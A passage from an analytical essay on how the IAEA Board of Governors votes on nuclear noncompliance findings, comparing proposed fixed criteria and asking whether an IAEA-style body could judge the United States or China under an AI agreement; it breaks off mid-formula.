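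| Grossi, 2025: no credible indications of a current secret programme | American intelligence agreed at the time; inspectors have since had too little access to check |

ElBaradei's weakest claim favoured Iran and Amano's weakest claim went against it, which fits the accusations of bias. But two examples are too few to prove a pattern, and both men hedged. ElBaradei was describing the evidence he had "to date", and Amano wrote only that the work might be continuing.

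Amano used images and photographs from governments hostile to Syria to reach his conclusion about the reactor, and he was almost certainly right. The Syrian case therefore also counts against the common assumption in these disputes that a Director General who relies on intelligence from an accused state's enemies must be serving them.

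## Voting blocs, Article IV rights and pressure from major powers

The Director General sends the same report to all 35 governors, so the evidence alone cannot explain why one government votes yes and another abstains at the same meeting. New evidence can help explain why a government changes its vote between meetings.

### The votes from 1993 to 2026

The table covers votes in which the Board found a state in noncompliance or reported it to the Security Council, and every vote on Iran since 2020. The Board votes in closed session, so the recent counts come from diplomats who spoke anonymously to news agencies such as the Associated Press. The diplomats usually say which states voted no but seldom which abstained. A dash marks an unconfirmed figure.

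| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | North Korea: finding and report | 29 at most | 2: China, Libya | 4 |
| February 2003 | North Korea: further finding and report | Overwhelming majority | – | – |
| September 2005 | Iran: finding | 22 | 1: Venezuela | 12: Algeria, Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam, Yemen |
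| February 2006 | Iran: report | 27 | 3: Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | 5: Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya, South Africa |
| June 2011 | Syria: finding and report | 17 | 6: Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia, Venezuela | 11, including Brazil, India, South Africa |
| June 2020 | Iran: access to two sites | 25 | 2: China, Russia | – |
| June 2022 | Iran: cooperation | 30 | 2: China, Russia | 3: India, Libya, Pakistan |
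| November 2022 | Iran: "essential and urgent" demands | 26 | 2: China, Russia | 5 |
| June 2024 | Iran: wider demands | 20 | 2: China, Russia | 12 |
| November 2024 | Iran: request for a comprehensive report | 19 | 3: Burkina Faso, China, Russia | 12 |
| June 2025 | Iran: second finding | 19 | 3: Burkina Faso, China, Russia | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran: access and uranium stocks | 19 | 3: China, Niger, Russia | 12 |
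| June 2026 | Iran: access and uranium stocks | 21 | 3: China, Niger, Russia | 10 |
| September 2026 | Iran: report | 23 | 3: China, Niger, Russia | 8 |

In June 2025, 19 of the Board's 35 members voted to find Iran in noncompliance, which is 54 per cent of the seats. Only yes and no votes count towards the result, and there were 22 of those, so the resolution passed with 86 per cent. The 11 abstentions made the majority look larger but did not decide the vote. If the abstainers had voted, the resolution would have needed 17 votes instead of 12, and it had 19.

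Eighteen votes are enough to pass a resolution, however the other members vote. Every resolution on Iran in the table received at least that many, and only the finding on Syria depended on abstentions. Abstaining on Iran could not block a resolution, but it could deny the sponsors a broad mandate. Iran made use of this after the June 2026 resolution, when its mission in Vienna spoke of a "shaky vote", according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*.

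Iran also lost a likely supporting vote in June 2025, when Venezuela could not vote because of unpaid dues. Venezuela had opposed the resolutions of 2005, 2006 and 2011. It did not vote in November 2024 either, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*.

### Why many developing states abstain

The Non-Aligned Movement is a group of about 120 mostly developing states that coordinate their positions at the IAEA. Many of its members were wary of the Board long before the dispute over Iran. Mayhew describes how governments argued over the Board's membership while drafting the Statute in 1956. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, they would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. Burma feared a "monopoly" by the main nuclear producers.

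The movement's main legal concern is Article IV of the NPT. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reported that Iran, Russia and China invoked it before the June 2026 vote, stressing an inalienable right to research, produce and use nuclear energy without discrimination. Other developing states have a stake in this even if they dislike Iran. Enriching uranium for power reactors is lawful under inspection, but if the Board can use an old reporting failure to press one country to stop, it might later do the same to another.

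Iran's case gave this fear some basis, because the Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment, including work that inspectors could monitor, and the Security Council made the suspension binding. The June 2025 finding did not require Iran to end enrichment to settle the matter, but three months later snapback restored the Council's order to suspend it.

Western governments can answer that Article IV protects only peaceful work done "in conformity with Articles I and II", which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons. When a state hides nuclear material, others cannot tell whether it is meeting that condition. This is a good reason to demand a full account of the material, but a weaker one for taking away the right, because Article IV does not mention Article III, the clause on inspections. The treaty has no provision for a state to lose its right to enrich by breaking its safeguards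 agreement, or to regain it afterwards.

A second grievance concerns Israel, which has never joined the NPT. The IAEA therefore inspects only particular items there, and the Board cannot find that Israel has failed to declare a weapons programme. *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (Rauf, 2024) dates some of the Board's politicization over Israel's nuclear capabilities to before 2002, when Rauf joined the Director General's office. The Board tried to address part of the complaint in its February 2006 resolution by linking a solution in Iran to the goal of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The grievance grew in June 2025, when Israel bombed facilities in Iran that the IAEA was inspecting. The complaint is a fair criticism of a treaty that binds only those who join, but it has no bearing on whether Iran declared its uranium.

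Many non-aligned governments would also rather not vote. When the Board decides by consensus, a small state does not have to side publicly with either Washington or Beijing. Iran's mission appealed to this preference in September 2026, complaining that the Board had "nonconsensually adopted" a political resolution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. But if the Board always waited for consensus, any member could block a finding, including the accused state if it held a seat. Abstaining is a compromise for governments that accept some of the evidence but dislike the resolution's sponsors or their methods.

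### Where the Non-Aligned Movement split

The Non-Aligned Movement did not vote as a bloc in September 2005, according to the full list of votes that Iran Watch published. Of its fourteen members on the Board, Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru and Singapore voted for the finding of noncompliance, Venezuela voted against it, and the other eight abstained. Its members again divided three ways in February 2006, when they cast all three votes against reporting Iran to the Security Council.

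An interest in enrichment did not determine a state's vote either. Brazil, an observer in the Non-Aligned Movement, was about to open its own enrichment plant and had much to lose from a narrow reading of Article IV. It abstained in 2005 but voted to report Iran five months later.

Few non-aligned governments defend Iran openly. In November 2025, Iran issued a joint statement with Russia, Belarus, China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Zimbabwe (The Caspian Post, *Iran and Seven Other Countries Release Joint Statement at IAEA*, 2025). Six of the eight signatories, including Iran, belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members. Syria had signed a similar statement in June 2024, before Assad fell, but did not sign this one.

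The movement's members have also backed milder demands. In June 2022 the Board told Iran to cooperate but did not declare a breach, and 30 members voted in favour. Only India, Libya and Pakistan abstained, according to La Prensa Latina's *IAEA board adopts 1st resolution since 2020 critical of Iran*.

### India's vote and its nuclear deal with Washington

India is the standard example of a government that may have voted under pressure. It was a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement and had built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, yet in September 2005 it voted to find Iran in breach of its duties under that treaty. That July, President George W. Bush had promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would seek to open civilian nuclear trade with India. Congress still had to change American law, so India had a strong reason not to anger Washington.

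India had other reasons to vote yes. A new nuclear power nearby would not have served its interests, and the resolution put off the report to the Security Council, which made it easier to support. The evidence in ElBaradei's November 2003 report was also strong enough to justify a yes vote on the merits. India has not voted reliably with the United States since that vote. It abstained on Syria in 2011 and on Iran in June 2022.

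The pending deal probably influenced India's vote, but the resolution would have passed easily without it. The vote mattered more to the sponsors as a symbol, because the support of a leading non-aligned state made it easier for them to deny that the finding was a Western project.

The deal then made the Article IV grievance worse. NPT members had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, partly in return for access to peaceful technology. India would get that technology without joining the treaty. Rauf describes the terms as "at par or better than for non-nuclear-weapon States".

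### Threats, letters and lobbying

Rauf's most serious allegations concern pressure on other governments. He writes that several ambassadors faced "career ending threats" if they did not support a safeguards agreement for a non-NPT state that was about to receive nuclear cooperation. He does not name the state, but the description fits only India. He says some of the ambassadors came to his office hoping for sympathy. He also says that one Board chair's government, under outside pressure, recalled and dismissed him because his delegation had abstained on a safeguards resolution.

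In another case, Rauf says, pressure blocked a draft noncompliance resolution about undeclared work in a "nuclear-dependent" state. He may mean South Korea, which relies on American nuclear protection. Rauf was well placed to hear about such pressure, but he gives no names or dates and does not say which governments made the threats, so outsiders cannot check his accounts. They are evidence that pressure happens, but they are too vague to show that it changed a particular result.

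Iran has also lobbied the Board. Before the June 2026 vote, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the foreign ministers of all the Board's members, reminding them that attacks on Iran had followed the June 2025 finding within a day. He questioned whether the Agency was again providing political cover for force. He encouraged each government to feel responsible for the next war but, according to Tehran Times' report of the letter, did not threaten any of them. But in September, Iran threatened to retaliate if the Board reported it. The retaliation was most likely to affect the Agency's inspectors rather than the governments that voted.

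Neither attempt seems to have worked, since the sponsors gained votes both times.

Iran's foreign ministry likewise claimed that the United States and its European allies had pressured Board members before the November 2025 vote, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Iran accuses US and its European allies of weaponizing IAEA*. This is plausible, since governments routinely lobby before votes, but the sponsors got no more votes than they had in June.

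Since November 2024, either Burkina Faso or Niger has joined Russia and China in voting no. Both countries have military governments that have turned away from France towards Russia. That shift is a more likely explanation for their votes than their views on Iran's uranium, although it does not prove that Russia asked for the votes.

### How Russia and China turned against the resolutions on Iran

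Russia and China did not support findings automatically, as China's vote in 1993 and both countries' abstentions in 2005 show. But after voting to report Iran in 2006, they also supported Board resolutions on Iran in November 2009, November 2011 and September 2012. They treated Syria differently, opposing the finding against it in 2011.

After 2012 the Board adopted no critical resolution on Iran until June 2020, as AFP's *IAEA passes resolution criticising Iran* notes. Russia and China voted against that resolution and all eight that followed.

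Their arguments changed too. In June 2024 they and six other states, including Iran, objected mainly to the sponsors' timing and tactics. Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, had died in a helicopter crash less than a month before, and Grossi had just been to Iran for talks. In the text The Iran Primer reproduced, the eight states accused the sponsors of trying to "micromanage" what Iran and the Secretariat could settle. But they also welcomed Iran's work with the Agency on "outstanding safeguards issues", and so accepted that there were issues to settle.

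By September 2026 Russia and China were disputing the Board's legal right to report Iran at all. In November they joined Iran in setting conditions for inspections. Al-Manar, a Hezbollah outlet that relays Iranian media, reported in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* that the three governments said verification could fully resume only after the attacks ended, all threats stopped and Iran had "credible assurances" that neither would recur. Few states could get such a guarantee from an enemy. If the Board accepted the condition, Iran could keep inspectors out for as long as it felt threatened.

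The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 fits the dates of the change better than Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia and China had helped to write the deal, and they blamed Washington for the crisis that followed. The invasion gave Russia more reason to oppose the West and to value Iran as a partner, but Russia had already voted no in 2020. The evidence does not explain the change either, because the case against Iran grew stronger between 2020 and 2025.

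Russia and China also had less to gain from cooperating. In 2006 they could veto or weaken any penalty that followed a report. Once snapback restored those penalties, a second report could add to the pressure on Iran without giving either country any control over the old sanctions.

### How much does alignment explain?

There seems to be no published statistical study of how governments vote on the Board. Such a study would require a record of who abstained, which the public counts rarely include. Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, asks the broader question of why some treaty violators are punished and others are not. He observes that the punishing state nearly always makes that decision. Rotte, Alberty and colleagues describe the Board as the place where governments decide the political consequences of a breach, and the Secretariat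 as more technical and independent. Both descriptions fit the Board's record, but neither measures how much alliances matter.

The September 2005 vote allows a rough test of whether members voted by bloc. Sixteen of the Board's 35 members belonged to NATO or the European Union or were close American allies in the Pacific (Australia, Japan and South Korea). All 16 voted for the finding, but only six of the other 19 did. All the members had the same report from ElBaradei, so the evidence cannot explain so sharp a divide.

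The divide does not prove that the allies voted on orders from Washington, since they may simply have agreed about the danger, and some had their own intelligence. In June 2024, according to The Washington Institute, the E3 pushed ahead with a resolution even though the United States had initially threatened to abstain because it preferred a comprehensive report from the Agency. The United States decided to vote with them only at the last moment.

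Changes in vote totals depend partly on which states hold the elected seats. Support for resolutions on Iran fell from 30 votes in June 2022 to 20 in June 2024, although Iran had become less cooperative. The terms of all 22 elected members ended in those two years. Turnover could account for the whole drop, though American hesitation and the prospect of talks may have contributed.

Turnover matters less when comparing votes within one Board year, which runs from September to September. The Board had the same members in November 2024 and June 2025. In between, Grossi delivered his comprehensive report, the fullest statement of the evidence since 2015. Both resolutions received 19 votes, with the same three states opposed. The report may have changed almost nobody's mind. But the June text was much harsher than the November one, so the report may instead have persuaded governments to accept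 a formal finding that they would otherwise have refused to support.

Iran's conduct seems to have mattered more after November 2025, when the sponsors gained four votes with no change in the Board's membership. They gained them even though the second American attack on Iran might have been expected to reduce their support. Governments did not have to decide whether a laboratory had interpreted a uranium particle correctly to see that Iran was keeping inspectors out.

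Alliances therefore explain the votes at the two ends of the Board much better than those in the middle. Even in 2005, the United States and its partners cast only 16 votes, two short of the 18 that guarantee a majority. The sponsors got six more from governments outside their alliances: Argentina, Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru and Singapore.

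## Would fixed criteria have changed the outcomes?

A fixed definition of noncompliance would give governments less room to vote with their allies, because anyone could compare the facts with the rule. Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of the IAEA's inspectorate, has campaigned for strict rules, under which the Board would also have found South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance. John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office, prefers criteria that the Board weighs case by case. With these, it would probably have reached the same verdicts, but nearly two years earlier in Iran's first case. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, reads the Agency's authority so narrowly that most of the Board's findings would be invalid.

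### Goldschmidt's strict rules

Goldschmidt starts from facts that inspectors can establish. Goldschmidt lists these as clear cases of noncompliance:

- diverting nuclear material or failing to declare it
- producing nuclear material without declaring it, for example by irradiating uranium in a reactor
- secretly using material in a nuclear facility after the Agency has exempted it from safeguards
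- obstructing inspectors or interfering with their equipment
- starting to build a nuclear facility, or changing its design, without telling the Agency

In *Safeguards Noncompliance*, Goldschmidt adds a test of intent, under which inspectors should ask whether any state organisation knew about the undeclared material, whatever its quantity. He treats a refusal of access as intentional by definition, and as noncompliance if the safeguards agreement gives inspectors the right to enter.

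This test would have ruled out South Korea's main excuse. The government said it had not known about the laser enrichment, but the state institute that did the work knew. But public institutes do much of the world's nuclear research, so the test could make almost any lapse by their staff look deliberate.

Goldschmidt also proposed that any report the Director General sends the Board about a single state should count as a report of noncompliance unless it states otherwise. The annual report on all states would not count. The rule would have ended Iran's argument about the missing word "noncompliance", but the Board would still have had to vote on a finding, and Goldschmidt accepts that it may decline to make one. The rule alone would therefore not have guaranteed a finding against South Korea.

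By 2010 he had softened his position on the Board. He still thought the Secretariat should have described the South Korean and Egyptian breaches as noncompliance, but he accepted that the Board could use different criteria. He said the Board should at least have adopted resolutions expressing concern.

### Carlson's criteria

Australia suggested guidelines in 2004, while the Board was considering South Korea and Egypt. The Board never adopted any, but Carlson developed the idea in *Defining Noncompliance*. Under his rule, a failure to declare material or activities is noncompliance if it is significant and its purpose is not clearly peaceful. The state then has to show that its purpose was peaceful.

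To judge how significant a breach is, Carlson asks whether the work involved enrichment, reprocessing or material usable in a bomb, whether the state meant to scale it up, and whether the breaches form a pattern. He also considers obstruction and the state's overall record. False statements and concealment suggest that a failure was deliberate.

Carlson applied five factors to seven states. He thought all seven had produced some undeclared bomb-usable material, though he noted Egypt had not separated any. He distinguished South Korea and Egypt from the other five because he saw no possible weapons-related work in their programmes and no plan to scale up.

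The criteria fit the Board's decisions well, but Carlson drew up the comparison after the Board had made those decisions. Some of his entries are debatable. He recorded no obstruction by South Korea, although it had twice refused to let inspectors visit the laser laboratory. In his 2022 study, he blamed the South Korean and Egyptian failures on problems such as poor training and weak regulators. That explanation is plausible for some unreported uranium metal, but less so for irradiated fuel that South Korea wrote off as never having been in a reactor. A governor who gave more weight to such false records could use Carlson's criteria to find South Korea in noncompliance.

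Carlson calls Goldschmidt's approach "rigid" and argues that judgment "does not necessarily entail politicization". He is right, but criteria this flexible would do little to expose a political judgment.

### Joyner's narrower mandate

The more modest of Joyner's two claims is easier to defend. In *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Legal Mandate of the IAEA*, a 2011 commentary in JURIST, he argued that the Agency may not investigate activities unrelated to nuclear material, even if they might help a state build a bomb. That limit would have ruled out much of the Agency's investigation of Iran's detonators and missile warheads. It would not have changed any finding, because the Board never based one on weapons research alone.

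In a 2012 text that NewsClick carried, Joyner concluded more broadly that the Agency may check only whether a state has diverted the material it declared, and that Iran was therefore in full compliance. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, rejected this in *“All” materials means all materials* (2012), where he pointed out that the safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material.

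The agreement's wording supports Ford. Joyner's reading would let a state escape safeguards by leaving material off its list. *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), on the blog Arms Control Law, objects that the Agency cannot rely on the Board's decisions to interpret its own legal mandate. That is a reasonable objection to the Agency's choice of authority, but the agreement's wording is enough without the Board's decisions.

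### The cases under each rule

In this table, "same" means the result the Board actually reached. The last column applies Joyner's broader claim literally.

| Case | What the Board did | When the deeming rule would have applied | Goldschmidt's list | Carlson's criteria | Only declared material counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Finding in April | February 1993 | Same | Same | Same, because it also refused ordinary inspections |
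| Iran, 2003 | No finding until September 2005 | November 2003 at the latest | Finding in November 2003 | Finding in November 2003 | Probably no finding |
| Libya, 2004 | Finding, reported for information only | February 2004 | Same | Same | No finding |
| South Korea, 2004 | No finding | November 2004 | Finding, reported for information only | Probably the same | Same |
| Egypt, 2005 | No finding | February 2005 | Finding, reported for information only | Same | Same |
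| Syria, 2011 | Finding in June | November 2008 | Finding possible from late 2008, for refusing access | Same | No finding |
| Iran, 2025 | Finding in June | Mid-2020 at the latest | Finding probably by mid-2020, for refusing access | Probably the same | No finding |

Neither Goldschmidt's rules nor Carlson's would have spared Iran a finding of noncompliance. Carlson writes that Iran was clearly in noncompliance in 2003. The 2025 case is less clear-cut under his criteria because the amount of missing uranium was small, but Iran's record and the questions it left unanswered would probably have been enough for a finding.

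Libya's case shows the flaw in counting only declared material. Under that rule, the Board could not have found Libya in noncompliance as long as its declared material stayed in place, even though Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme.

A stricter procedure might also have given the Board a refusal of access on which to base its finding on Syria. Goldschmidt wanted the Board to give Syria 30 days from November 2008 to open the suspected sites, and then to ask for a special inspection. Bruno Pellaud, another former head of the inspectorate, also thought a refused special inspection would have made a stronger case, according to Findlay.

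### Would the Secretariat soften its reports?

Under the deeming rule, the Director General could protect a state in a new way, by stating in his report that it was not about noncompliance. He could also leave the matter for the annual report. Goldschmidt considers this risk very low, arguing that the Secretariat would destroy confidence in safeguards if it played down a breach that later turned out to be part of a hidden programme. The Board could also soften the consequences itself, as it did for Libya.

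The Secretariat's behaviour over Syria is less reassuring. Findlay, drawing on leaked American cables, describes a briefing about Syria's refusal to allow a routine inspection of its research reactor. The Agency's legal adviser told governments that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations". American diplomats reported that he audibly began to say "violation" before stopping himself. Olli Heinonen, then head of the inspectorate, said privately that he would have called it noncompliance. But he too was considering how governments would react, and doubted that they would support a special inspection unless they first strongly supported the routine one.

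Officials were therefore choosing their words carefully even though no word automatically started a procedure, and they would have more reason to do so under the deeming rule. The Secretariat had also left highly enriched uranium particles in Egypt out of its report to the Board for 2007, the kind of omission Goldschmidt thought unlikely.

### Would states stop confessing?

Automatic findings might discourage states from admitting past breaches, but South Korea's behavior in 2004 suggests that a finding without a penalty does not. It disclosed its laser enrichment that August, five months after the Board had found Libya in noncompliance without penalizing it. But South Korea then lobbied hard to avoid the same finding, so the label did matter to it. Its new Additional Protocol was also about to give inspectors wider access, which left it less choice about confessing.

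Libya would probably still have confessed under Goldschmidt's rules, because the Board found it in noncompliance anyway and the rewards came from individual governments. Fixed penalties would be more likely to deter a confession, because a state considering one would want to know that cooperation could still protect it from them.

### Would diplomacy have lost its room in 2003?

In October 2003 the E3 offered to keep Iran's case away from the Security Council if Iran suspended enrichment and accepted wider inspections. Under a strict definition of noncompliance, they could not have offered to prevent a finding. They could still have offered to delay the report to the Council, because the Statute sets no deadline for it. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in noncompliance but delayed the report, so a mandatory finding would still have left some room to bargain.

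Iran might have rejected that bargain. Carlson attributes the delay to fear that Iran would stop cooperating or leave the NPT, and to doubt that the Security Council could agree on a response. But waiting also had a drawback, because Iran had much more to give up by the time the Council ordered it to stop enriching in 2006. Goldschmidt points out in a 2008 paper that in November 2003 Iran had neither a working plant to make uranium hexafluoride nor a working centrifuge plant at Natanz.

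### Standing Security Council resolutions

Goldschmidt also wanted the Security Council to agree on consequences before anyone knew which state would face them. He had proposed a version of this by 2006, in a Carnegie Endowment paper. In the 2008 version, a standing resolution would commit the Council to these steps after the Board had found a state in noncompliance:

1. If the state did not cooperate fully, the Agency could ask for more powers. The Council would automatically adopt a binding resolution giving inspectors wider access to people, documents and sites.
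2. If the Director General could not report full cooperation within 60 days, the Council would order the state to suspend enrichment and reprocessing.
3. If the state had still not complied after another 60 days, the Council would order all countries to suspend military cooperation with it.

A separate resolution would cover a state that left the NPT after a noncompliance finding. The Council would treat the withdrawal as a threat to international peace, and the IAEA would seal and eventually remove the nuclear equipment and material the state had obtained under safeguards.

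Bennett Ramberg, another former State Department official, wanted much harsher steps. *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* (Ford, 2009) quotes his schedule, under which a state that resisted would face a trade embargo in the third week, a blockade in the seventh and military action in the ninth.

Goldschmidt believes that if his resolution had existed before 2003, the Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003. Iran could not have bargained with its cooperation and the suspension of enrichment, because the Council would have required both. If the first 60-day period had begun in December, it would have ended around February 2004, when ElBaradei reported that Iran had left out some of its centrifuge research. The Council could then have ordered a suspension more than two years earlier than it did.

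But the process would still have depended on a vote in Vienna. Under the standing resolution, governments that feared driving Iran out of the NPT would no longer have doubted that the Council would act, but they would have been even more reluctant to make a finding that could lead automatically to binding orders. The Board might have made no finding at all in 2003.

### Why the Council has not adopted one

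The main obstacle is the veto, which lets any permanent member stop the Council from acting against a state. Under an automatic system, Ford explains, the permanent members would have to agree among themselves to stop the action. The important decision would pass to the Board, where none of them has a veto. Ford saw no reason for Russia or China to accept this. Ford, who had attended Board meetings on Iran from 2003, also thought the Board too politicized to trust with such power.

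Ford also raised an objection about what would count as a remedy. If a state could avoid penalties by giving inspectors access to whatever they had discovered, it would risk little by hiding the rest. Yet a rule that punished states even after they cooperated would discourage confessions like Libya's. Someone would have to judge whether the cooperation was genuine, and that judgment would be as open to political pressure as the Board's judgments are now.

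The legal objection is weaker. In *IAEA Legal Standards*, an exchange with Ford, Joyner argued that one international organisation cannot enlarge another's authority "by fiat". But the Council can impose duties on states, and in 1991 it made Iraq accept inspectors with exceptional powers. Ford at first doubted that the Council could do this in advance for an unnamed state, but found no persuasive reason why it couldn't. A more practical flaw in Goldschmidt's design is that if each step needs a new resolution, a permanent member can break its promise and veto it. To prevent this, the standing resolution would have to create the obligations itself.

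In September 2009 the Security Council adopted resolution 1887, which stressed that noncompliance must be brought to its attention but set no automatic consequences. Goldschmidt was still calling for automatic consequences in *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea for Safeguarding the Foundations of Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011).

A 2009 Carnegie Endowment paper proposed a legal consequence instead. NPT members would agree that noncompliance with safeguards violates Article III of the treaty, and would presume that the worst deliberate cases also violate Article II, the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) argues that noncompliance does not in itself violate the treaty, because the treaty only obliges a state to conclude a safeguards agreement. The presumption would also make each finding a more serious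 accusation, so the Board might be slower to adopt one.

Snapback is the closest the Council has come to Goldschmidt's idea, but it covered only Iran, lasted ten years and was part of a deal the permanent members had negotiated themselves. Russia and China still refused to recognise the result. Under a standing resolution, they would have to give up the veto in a similar way, but permanently and for any state, including their future allies.

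Ford thought only a modest version had a chance of adoption, one limited to extra inspection powers and safeguards that would continue after a state left the NPT. The Council has not adopted that version as a general rule either.

The Secretariat can put some pressure on states without the Council by naming them in its annual safeguards report. According to Goldschmidt, the report for 2000 named five states that had not agreed to give early notice of new nuclear plants. A year later only Iran had still not agreed, and it did so in February 2003. Findlay opposes automatic findings, but he and Goldschmidt both want the annual report to include more about individual states, and Findlay also wants it published.

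## Could an international body find the United States or China in noncompliance with an AI agreement?

Fixed criteria can help only with states that have accepted inspection. The United States and China have not accepted international inspection of their work on artificial intelligence (AI), and as of early December 2026 they had no binding agreement on AI that either could break. No international body can therefore find them in noncompliance. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but China has not signed it, and it creates no body that rules on breaches. A United Nations scientific panel monitors the evidence on AI risk, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls AI developers, but that work does not include judging states.

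Several researchers have proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The IAEA's record gives some idea of how such an agency would handle a great power, although the Board has never had to judge one.

### The dialogue that began in September 2026

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments announced no limits on AI development, so inspectors would have no limits to check.

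In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

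The closest thing the United States and China have to a shared rule is their leaders' agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, and it would be very hard to enforce. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

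The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China gives up little by taking this position as long as no UN body can inspect its laboratories. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that state consent was "of paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court and "other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping, Trump, Putin Meet In Historic Summit, Discuss 'What Is Democracy'*. They were not talking about AI, but they would probably object to an AI agency on the same grounds if it ruled against one of them.

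### Who would decide on a breach?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published an unusually detailed draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. It measures a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP.

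| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is about a third of the computing power that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. States would also have to declare every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and update the list at least every 90 days.

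An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could make new decisions only by consensus, and either member could veto what the technical staff decided. Any state could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but the Council would have to approve it unanimously. The host country would then have 24 hours to open the site, would have a say in choosing the inspectors, and would face no more than 20 such inspections a year.

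Under these rules the United States or China could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, while every other country would have to accept what those two decided. No member of the IAEA's Board has a veto, although Scher and colleagues write that the Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors".

They take challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which deals with this problem better. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The United States, Russia and China all accepted this rule, although no state is known to have requested such an inspection.

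Scher and colleagues included the veto because they thought powerful states would join only if the agreement suited their interests. Their agreement would also let the United States and China each run its own verification, and would require the technical staff to give both countries everything they learn. In practice, each country would judge the other's compliance.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a much more modest body, which would ask AI developers who can stop their systems. Its members would come from fields such as AI safety, public health and law. They would check whether each answer included a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone had used or independently tested, then publish their verdicts with reasons. An admission that nobody had used or tested a stop would also count. The body could embarrass an American company, but it would not assess whether the United States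 had complied with an agreement.

Other proposals follow the IAEA model more closely. Belfield wants an International AI Agency alongside a chip agreement modelled on the NPT, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal that the United Nations convene an agency and that the United States and China negotiate a first version by 2028. If such an agency also copied the IAEA's voting rules, it could in principle find a great power in noncompliance.

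### The inspections that nuclear powers accept

None of the six countries that the IAEA's Board has found in noncompliance is a permanent member of the Security Council. The NPT does not require the permanent members to accept inspections, so the absence of findings against them is not evidence that they behave better.

They do accept some inspections voluntarily. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries had feared that inspections would burden their companies while American competitors escaped. All five recognised nuclear powers later signed "voluntary offer" agreements, which work roughly as follows:

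1. The state lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open and leaves out anything of military importance.
2. The Agency chooses a few facilities from the list.
3. Inspectors verify the nuclear material in those facilities, though the state can withdraw material or take a facility off the list.

The Agency draws a conclusion only about the facilities it selected. It does not try to establish whether the country has undeclared material elsewhere, which was the main question in Iran and Syria.

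An AI version might let inspectors into a few commercial data centres that the United States or China had chosen. Inspectors could test their methods and confirm that those centres had not run prohibited training, but they would learn nothing about secret data centres. This could still be a useful start, and Scher and colleagues also suggest reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

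### A prohibited training run before a 35-seat board

Suppose the United States and China have both joined an agency with the IAEA's voting rules and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. One accuses a company in the other of exceeding the limit, and the agency's head sends the board a report based partly on intelligence from the accuser.

**The evidence.** If a company uses n chips with a top speed of p operations per second for t seconds, and training takes up a share u of their capacity, the size of the run is

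C = n × p × u × t

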